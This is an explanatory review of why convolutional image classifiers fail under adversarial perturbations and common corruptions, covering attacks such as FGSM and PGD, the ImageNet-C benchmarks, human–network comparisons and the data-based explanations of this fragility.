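# Why convolutional networks are fragile to small image changes, and the biologically inspired remedies

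## Convolutional networks, adversarial perturbations and corruption tests

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that classifies images by passing them through layers of small learned filters. These networks could read handwritten digits by 1989, and after 2012 they became the main method for most image recognition. However, a change too faint for a person to notice can make them misclassify an image, and noise or blur reduces their accuracy more than it reduces people's. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image that someone computes to cause a misclassification. A *common corruption* is ordinary damage, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, that is not designed to fool the network.

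Researchers disagree about the cause of this fragility. Some attribute it to what the networks learn from their data. Others suspect that the networks lack something the brain has, which is a natural idea because their design came partly from studies of the visual cortex.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and programs often rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a popular test set with ten categories, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet holds over a million larger photographs in a thousand categories.

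The first layer of the network applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. For example, a three-by-three filter for a grey image might have weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sum is 0 over a patch of even brightness and 3 over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, so this filter detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. A filter's responses across the whole image form a *feature map*, and each filter in the layer produces one.

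*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes two simple operations that follow filtering. Rectification replaces every negative response with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of filter layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Max-pooling keeps only the largest response in each small block of the map, so the exact position of an edge matters less. The network repeats this pattern several times, and units in later layers draw on increasingly large parts of the image. The final layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer has one unit per category. A function called softmax converts its scores (the *logits*) into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The category with the highest number is the network's answer.

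Using the same filter across the whole image means a network has far fewer parameters to learn. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a small digit classifier with 40,970 units but only 9,898 parameters.

Training sets those numbers using a *loss* function, which measures how badly the output for each labelled image fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the training program shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can just as easily compute how the loss would change if each *pixel*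 changed slightly, and most attacks depend on that.

### The ventral stream and the feedforward simplification

The pattern of filtering and pooling goes back to experiments on cats. In the mid-twentieth century the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found simple cells in the primary visual cortex that respond best to a bar at one angle and in one place. They also found complex cells, which prefer a particular angle but respond just as strongly when the bar shifts a little. They concluded that a complex cell probably collects signals from several simple cells with slightly different locations. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a working model of this idea, the Neocognitron, which alternated layers of simple-type and complex-type units several times. Modern networks keep that arrangement but can learn differently. The Neocognitron adjusted its weights through exposure to unlabelled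 images, while AlexNet, the eight-layer network whose ImageNet results made convolutional networks famous in 2012, learned from labels.

The *ventral stream* is the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Signals travel from the retina through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus to V1, the primary visual cortex, and then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 cover small patches of the visual field and respond to simple features such as edges. Neurons in later areas cover larger patches and respond to more complex features. IT neurons respond selectively to the identity of an object while tolerating changes in its position, size, pose and background, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. Lindsay treats each stack of convolution, rectification and pooling as an approximation to one of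 these areas.

The approximation leaves out much of the wiring. The cortex also has *lateral* connections within an area and *top-down* connections from higher areas to lower ones. A review of the anatomy and theory, *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024), reports direct connections between about two-thirds of all possible pairs of areas, usually in both directions and at similar densities. Another review, *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, reports that backward projections outnumber forward ones in most cases. It also lists shortcuts, such as a direct path from V1 to V4. The reviews differ on the proportions, but both indicate that top-down connections are a substantial part of the system.

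A *feedforward* network has no return paths at all. Signals travel once from the image to the answer, and the architecture fixes the number of processing steps in between. The term rules out loops only. A feedforward network may have hundreds of layers, and some of its connections may skip ahead over several of them, as in the widely used ResNet family. Spoerer and colleagues write the difference as a sum. In a feedforward layer, a unit in layer m receives:

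input = (bottom-up weights × activity of layer m − 1) + bias

With lateral and top-down connections, the network runs for several time steps on the same image, and at step t the unit receives:

input = (bottom-up weights × activity of layer m − 1 at step t) + (lateral weights × activity of layer m at step t − 1) + (top-down weights × activity of layer m + 1 at step t − 1) + bias

At the opening step there is no earlier activity, so the two extra terms are zero and the network makes an ordinary forward pass.

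Any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps is equivalent to a deeper feedforward network with a copy of its layers for each step, all sharing the same weights. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) accept this equivalence in *Going in circles is the way forward* but still argue for recurrence, mainly on practical grounds. A recurrent network can reuse a small amount of hardware many times and can run for longer on a hard image. The equivalent feedforward network may be too deep to fit in a skull or to train on a real computer. Any claim that networks are fragile because they lack recurrence must therefore be about what they learn under realistic limits, not what a feedforward network could compute in principle.

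A standard convolutional network corresponds to roughly the first 150 milliseconds of vision, when signals flow mostly forward, although some rapid feedback occurs even then. Lindsay therefore advises anyone comparing networks with people or animals to show the images briefly and follow them with a masking pattern, which interrupts much of the recurrent processing.

### The size limit on a perturbation

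Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the network, θ for its weights and L for the loss. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, state the attacker's problem in one line:

δ = argmax L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In words, the attack looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, the attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. However, a high loss does not guarantee a wrong answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, counts a perturbation as successful only when the top-scoring category is no longer y.

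The bars around δ stand for a measure of its size, and the choice of measure affects which changes the attacker may make. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the common measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The L∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single colour value, however many values change. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

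The usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Stored colour values run from 0 to 255, so each red, green and blue value may change by at most 8 levels. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values in the image may change at once. For ImageNet, RobustBench sets a tighter limit of 4/255. Some papers give the limit in levels rather than as a fraction of 255, so ε = 8 in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) is the same limit as 8/255.

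RobustBench also has an L2 ranking for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.5. Under this limit, an attack can change every value in the image by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by about 127 levels, half the full range, which the L∞ limit would forbid. Changing every value by the 8 levels that the L∞ limit allows gives an L2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit. Because each limit allows changes that the other forbids, a defence that holds under one may fail under the other.

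Both measures approximate human perception imperfectly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Most people wouldn't notice a photograph shifting one pixel to the left, but the shift greatly changes the colour values along every sharp edge. Croce and colleagues consider resistance to small perturbations of this sort necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

### How an attack finds the perturbation

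Trying every allowed δ is hopeless, so attackers follow the gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest way to do it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓL lists how steeply the loss rises or falls as each colour value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value goes up by ε if increasing it would raise the loss and down by ε if increasing it would lower the loss. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, no other change within the L∞ limit could raise it more, because the limit applies to each value separately and moving any value by less than ε would gain nothing.

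Real loss functions curve, and a slope measured at the original image may mislead a full step away. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps instead and measures the slope afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls the image back whenever a step has carried it outside the budget. Under an L∞ limit this just means clipping each value to within ε of where it started. Su and Kempe use a typical setting of 20 steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. A value that moves up at every step reaches the limit after four of them, and the projection holds it there unless the slope changes sign and brings it back. Attackers commonly begin from a random point inside the budget and repeat the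 run from other points, since the loss has many separate peaks. (The word "descent" is a convention: the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

In this form, both methods are *untargeted*, meaning that any wrong category counts as success. A *targeted* attack chooses a specific wrong category in advance and changes the image to lower the loss for that category.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers generally can't compute it exactly, so they run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. If PGD finds a successful perturbation for 60 out of 100 images, robust accuracy on those 100 is at most 40%, and a better attack might lower that bound. Figures measured this way are therefore upper bounds, and a defence that hides the gradient from the attacker (*gradient masking*)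 can score well without being robust.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a *white-box* attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. FGSM and PGD are white-box methods, because computing the gradient requires the weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can do little more than submit images and see the output. If the output includes confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient by trial and error. If it includes only a label, the attack is harder, and the attacker has to search along the boundary between two categories.

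A *transfer* attack does not require access to the target network's internals. The attacker trains a substitute network, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting images to the target, hoping that it will misclassify them too. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that the attacker may not even need a labelled data set, because the target's outputs can label the substitute's training images.

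Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers test with it because they want to know the worst case. For the same reason, they ask for *adaptive* attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. *Adversarial training* means attacking a network throughout its training and adjusting its weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, each paired with its correct label.

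### Common corruptions and ImageNet-C

Average performance is the natural measure of resistance to common corruptions such as fog, because no attacker chooses them, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Corruptions are also plainly visible, and no budget ε applies to them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images. Networks do not train on these images, and the test has 75 damaged versions of the set.

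| Group | Main corruptions | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The test is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not been trained on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 main corruptions and ask anyone who does so to declare it. They supply the four extra types so that researchers can tune a method without using the test corruptions. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, but uniform noise resembles some of the noise in the test, so it is unclear whether that noise is still new to a network trained this way.

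Some corruptions are harder than others, and the scoring allows for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet. For a corruption c, with the error rates added up over severities 1 to 5, the corruption error is:

CE(c) = (sum of the network's five error rates) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

Suppose a network misclassifies 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of images at five increasing levels of fog. Its errors sum to 2.5. If AlexNet's errors on the same images sum to 4.0, the network's score for fog is 2.5 ÷ 4.0, or 62.5%. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of these scores over all 15 types of corruption. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, so a network that does worse than AlexNet scores above 100%.

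A network can get a low mCE by classifying images well in general, without being especially resistant to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. If the network in the fog example gets 20% of clean images wrong and AlexNet gets 40% wrong, the sums fall to 1.5 and 2.0 and the relative score is 75%, so part of the network's apparent advantage came from its better accuracy on clean images.

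A lower mCE can also come from improvement on only a few corruptions. A method that halves AlexNet's errors on the three noise corruptions and matches AlexNet on the other twelve lowers the mCE from 100% to 90%, though it does nothing for blur, weather or compression, so it helps to read the scores for each corruption alongside the mean. RobustBench instead ranks networks on corrupted images by average accuracy, where higher is better and AlexNet is not the baseline, so its figures are not directly comparable with an mCE.

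## Where networks fail and people do not

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that deep networks have adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. They found such changes for every network and every image they tried. It had seemed safe to assume that a network which recognises a photograph will also recognise a near-identical copy, since a tiny change does not alter what the photograph shows.

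### The discovery of adversarial perturbations

Unlike the later FGSM and PGD, the method of Szegedy and colleagues had no fixed budget. It was a targeted attack that searched for the smallest change that would produce the chosen wrong answer. For an image x with m colour values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label l, the problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

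Here r is the perturbation, and the last condition keeps every colour value within the legal range. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum under the same range condition:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

One term keeps the change small, the other pulls the network's output towards the label l, and c sets the balance between them. The search used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimisation method, and tried different values of c to approximate the smallest change that produced the label l.

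They used this method to make AlexNet label a series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the square root of the average squared change per value, was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 levels in an image file. They had to magnify the changes tenfold to make them visible in print.

Random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial images lie in "pockets" that random sampling almost never finds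 because they are so rare, but that are scattered widely enough for almost every image to have one nearby. They had not measured how common the pockets are.

They also expected the smallest perturbation for an image to be an accident of one training run. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and computed perturbations against a network trained on one half. They then showed the perturbed test images to two other networks, one trained on the same half but with different layer sizes, and one with the same layer sizes but trained on the other half.

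| Images shown | Error, same data and different layers | Error, different data and same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest perturbations (distortion about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise of similar size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations transferred only weakly to the network with different training data, but slightly larger ones fooled it on 43% of the images. The quirks of a single training set cannot explain that. However, these were small networks without convolutions. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reports relatively low transfer between deep convolutional networks on ImageNet, again using the smallest perturbations that work.

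Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits ran from 2.75 for the first convolutional layer to 11 for the fifth, and their product across all eight layers is about 790,000. Because this is only an upper limit, its size does not prove that small perturbations can fool the network, but a low value would have ruled that out.

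### Accuracy under the standard budgets

The usual perturbation limit of 8/255 is far more than an attacker needs against an ordinary network. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest L∞ perturbation of each image that would fool a ResNet-18 trained on greyscale CIFAR-10. The average was 1.34/255, about a sixth of the usual limit, with a standard deviation of 0.70/255.

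Robust accuracy at that budget is therefore about zero, and this was still true in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested two undefended face classifiers that identified 95.8% and 95.0% of clean images correctly. It used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 1,024 images with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Neither classifier identified a single image correctly under all four attacks. One of the attacks, Square, uses random search and needs no gradient. Square alone reduced one classifier's accuracy to 0.2% and the other's to zero, so an attacker would not have needed the weights.

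The collapse depends on how the network is trained. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) confirmed the scores of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers under AutoAttack at 4/255. The classifiers kept 42.2% to 62.3% accuracy, far above zero but 17 to 29 percentage points below their accuracy on clean images.

### The first ImageNet-C results

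The first networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich scored on ImageNet-C were the well-known designs of 2012 to 2016, all trained on clean images only.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but its mean corruption error (mCE) was only 23% lower. It made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changed and 89% as many under frosted-glass blur. From AlexNet to the ResNets, networks became better at recognising objects, but their relative scores barely improved because the same corruption still reduced their accuracy by about as much.

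In an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich called these "superhuman" classifiers "decidedly subhuman". They relied on other researchers' experiments for the evidence about people.

### People and networks on the same degraded images

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to tell ten dog breeds apart. Participants first studied 25 photographs of each breed. They then correctly identified 92.9% of a set of clean photographs, not counting one person excluded for scoring 8%. In the main test, each new photograph appeared with its heaviest blur or noise first, so that nobody could recognise a blurred dog from having seen it sharp. If a participant got it wrong, a cleaner version appeared later.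 The networks went through the same procedure.

People did much better than all three networks (VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50) on both blurred and noisy images. Further training on such images helped the networks but left them well below people. People's accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the reverse was true of the networks. The networks' mistakes also correlated little with people's.

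Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran a larger and more tightly controlled comparison in a laboratory. It covered twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials, though only five or six people took part in most of the experiments, and three in the one on colour. Each trial followed the same sequence:

1. A fixation mark appeared for 300 milliseconds.
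2. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds.
3. A noise mask replaced it for another 200 milliseconds.
4. The participant had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair.

For the noise experiment, the researchers turned each photograph grey and cut its contrast to 30%, so all its pixel values lay between 0.35 and 0.65. They then added a random number between −w and w to every pixel, with eight settings of w from 0 to 0.9. At w = 0.35, the noise could shift a pixel by more than 0.3, the full range from darkest to lightest in the low-contrast picture.

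As the noise increased, the accuracy of VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 fell much sooner than people's. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image, while people still spread their answers across the categories. People were also clearly more accurate on images that were blurred, reduced to fine detail, rotated or locally scrambled in any of three ways. They were only slightly more accurate on images with low contrast or either of two changes to their frequency content, and accuracy differed little between people and networks on images with colours removed or inverted.

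Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks, based on ResNet-50, directly on distorted images. Each one beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. Dodge and Karam's networks had not done so, but they had started from weights learned on clean images, and the dog data set had only 250 training photographs. An ordinary feedforward design can therefore recognise objects in heavy noise.

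Training a network on one distortion hardly improved its performance on others, however. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise. Training on eight distortions at once did not solve the problem either. When the training set left out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy on the missing type was 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it and about 6% for guessing.

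This result is striking because the two kinds of noise look alike to people, but the researchers had only informal impressions to support that. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) supplied better evidence in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They tested 7,718 people online, showing each image for 200 milliseconds and using 16 categories. They found no statistically significant difference between people's accuracy curves for uniform, Gaussian, shot and impulse noise (impulse noise is salt-and-pepper noise in colour). Most of the networks they tested came closer to human performance on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise.

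Shen and colleagues also wanted a fairer scale of damage, because the same corruption setting can ruin one photograph and barely affect another. They scored each image from 0 to 1 by the estimated share of its visual information that had been lost. By this measure, ImageNet-C's five severity levels covered only 33% to 59% of the possible range for the nine corruptions they checked. They plotted accuracy against damage for people and for 21 networks, and calculated how much of the area under the human curve also lay under each network's curve. A network that did at least as well as people at every level of damage would score 100%.

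| Corruption | Standard ResNet-50 | After retraining on such images |
|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 64% | 83% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57% | 77% |
| Frost | 52% | 69% |

No network matched human accuracy across the full range of distortion, and the gap was widest for blur. But the best networks were more accurate than people on Gaussian noise once more than about 85% of the visual information was lost.

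In other comparisons, the human lead shrinks or disappears. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), based on 85,120 trials with 90 people, reports that the best models beat people on most of the distorted image sets, although they made different mistakes. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and a range of models on six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people. These findings are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, who used different distortions and required models to match people at every level of damage, which is harder than winning on average.

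### How fair the comparisons are

The 200-millisecond limit puts people at a disadvantage. Geirhos and colleagues chose it, together with the mask, to limit feedback in the brain. People still did better on noise and blur, so their advantage there cannot depend entirely on slow, repeated processing. Dodge and Karam set no time limit. Their participants typically spent about six seconds on each clean test photograph and could look at sample pictures of the breeds while deciding, so the experiment compares a network's single pass with a person's considered judgement. Participants in the *LAION-C* experiment had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, which makes lack of time a less plausible reason that the best models outperformed them.

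Scores also depend on the choice of categories. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and few people know them all. With 16 everyday categories, a network that mistakes one terrier for another still gets credit for "dog", because the researchers add up its probabilities for all the ImageNet dog breeds. This is reasonable for both people and networks, but scores from studies that use different categories are not directly comparable. Guessing gives about 6% accuracy with 16 categories and 10% with Dodge and Karam's ten breeds.

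Geirhos and colleagues took the test photographs for their 2018 experiment from ImageNet's training set, so the three ready-made networks had probably learned from undistorted versions of the same pictures. This favoured the networks, and the true gap may have been larger than the one measured. The small number of participants, one of them an author, is a weakness, but the much larger sample of Shen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Researchers still rely on the 2018 data, which is the main benchmark in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026).

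Prior experience is the hardest thing to equalise between people and networks. People have spent years looking through rain, in dim light and at things out of focus, while ImageNet networks are trained mostly on clean photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people had never met many of their exact manipulations, but long experience of many kinds of damage might prepare a person for a new kind. Their own test of this idea used eight distortions, far fewer than a person meets in a lifetime. The human results therefore show that broad robustness is possible, but not whether it comes from the structure of the visual system or from experience.

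Newer networks trained on huge collections of web images may do well on ImageNet-C because those collections already include similar corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and compression in one such collection, LAION, so they invented distortions that are rare online.

### Two separate failures

Image corruptions reduce the accuracy of people as well as networks. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, human accuracy fell slowly as the corruption became more severe, then quickly past a turning point. The difference between people and networks is one of degree, and it varies with the type of corruption, the severity and the network.

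Under an adversarial perturbation, an ordinary network goes from near-perfect accuracy to none on images that people still recognise easily. Whether such images influence people at all is a question for separate experiments. The comparison favours people, because the attacker computes the change from the gradient of one particular network, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person. A person looking at an image made to fool AlexNet is like a second network facing a transfer attack. The smallest perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues lost most of their effect on other networks, so some of people's apparent immunity may arise because the images were not designed to fool them.

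Networks can fail on small image changes even without an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. They counted how often each network's answer changed and found the networks surprisingly unstable. A defence called adversarial logit pairing made the answers substantially steadier, even though attackers could already defeat it.

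A change that helps with corruptions can make a network easier to attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on the standard ImageNet set with models trained on a larger version. More data made both convolutional networks and transformers (a newer design that does not rely on convolution) more resistant to corruptions, but made the transformers less resistant to adversarial attacks.

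## The view that fragility comes from the data and the geometry of learning

Classifiers that are neither deep nor convolutional can also have adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is little more than one weighted sum of the pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits. When FGSM changed every pixel by a quarter of the full range, the model misclassified 99%, although people can still read the altered digits. If such a simple model fails in the same way as a deep network, the cause may be something trained classifiers share rather than a part of the brain that convolutional networks lack. Some researchers look for the cause in the geometry of inputs with thousands of numbers, and others in the patterns that help a classifier fit its training data.

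### How small changes add up

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. FGSM then finds the most harmful change within an L∞ limit, and every term pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m:

change in score = ε × m × n

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size m = 0.001 and ε is 4/255, an aligned change moves the score by about 2.4. If the score is the difference between two categories' logits, that multiplies the odds between them by more than ten. When the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by ε × m × √n, or about 0.006. The aligned change is therefore √n, or 388, times as effective. This accounts for the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

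This view also accounts for the poor results of training on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Adding or subtracting ε at random during training lowered that only to 86.2%, whereas training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close to linear because designers choose units that are easy to train, and these are nearly linear over much of their range. On this view, fragility is a side effect of making networks easy to train. A large enough network could represent a robust function, but ordinary training does not require it to.

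*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. A network with rectified units is made of many linear pieces, and the strict form of the linear argument requires an image and its FGSM version to lie on the same piece. The paper found that they don't, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction, which rules out the strict form. A looser form could still hold, because a function can rise steadily even if its slope changes many times.

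The formula also suggests that larger images should be easier to attack, though training could offset this by making the weights smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of inputs to the network grew, across several image data sets and network designs. They left open whether the data or the network design is responsible.

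### From errors in noise to nearby attacks

A classifier's mistakes in random noise give an estimate of how close its nearest adversarial perturbation is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, began with the case in which the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Let d be the L2 distance from the image to the boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has standard deviation σ however many inputs there are. So:

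error rate in noise = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. An error rate of 1% corresponds to t = −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away from the clean image. The noise is typically much longer, because it also spreads over all the directions that do not lead toward the boundary. Its typical length is σ√n, or about 39 for 150,528 inputs. A classifier that gets 99% of these noisy copies right therefore misclassifies some image about 170 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is.

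The formula also shows how demanding the usual limits on image changes are. A classifier with a flat boundary can withstand every change up to RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5 only if it misclassifies at most Φ(−5) of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, or about one in 3.5 million.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the rule on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. For one photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The rule predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024, so the rule is a guide to typical distances but can be far off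 for a single image.

Ford and colleagues also drew flat slices through the space of images, each containing a clean image, an error found by adding noise and an error found by PGD. In the slices that matched the rule, both errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. This is simpler than the scattered "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had conjectured.

One part of the argument holds for a decision boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the geometry of high-dimensional space, implies that if a classifier of any architecture misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, since it keeps the typical copy as far from an error as that error rate allows. The result applies to noisy images, not clean ones.

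If attacks and noise errors have the same source, a remedy for one should help with the other. In CIFAR-10 networks, training on Gaussian noise improved resistance to attacks, and adversarial training improved accuracy on noise and blur. Several published defences that only masked the gradient did not improve accuracy on noise, so a noise test would have revealed their weakness. However, the link does not extend to all corruptions. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one, and it also did worse on fog. Adversarial training made an MNIST network resistant to small perturbations but did not improve its accuracy on noise.

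### Predictive patterns that people do not see

The geometric arguments do not explain what a perturbation changes in the image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it changes features that people do not notice but that are real evidence of the image's category.

They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning its sign tends to match the label. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. For example, if y · f(x) averages 0.3 and allowed changes can lower that average by 0.5, it becomes −0.2 and the feature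 tends to point to the wrong category. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so networks learn both kinds.

Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean images.
2. Choose a wrong category for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network gives that answer.
3. Label the perturbed image with the wrong category. A picture that looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
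4. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
5. Test the new network on clean images with their correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. The labels either were random or followed a fixed rule that replaced each category with another.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
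| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet has fewer and broader categories than the full set.) The last row gives the strongest evidence, because a network that learned what the pictures visibly showed would have called real dogs "cats" and scored close to zero. The actual network scored higher, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

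Ilyas and colleagues also tried the opposite, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy, even when its architecture differed from that of the network used to rebuild them. Since only the data had changed, this is some of the best evidence against the idea that networks are fragile because they lack a biological part.

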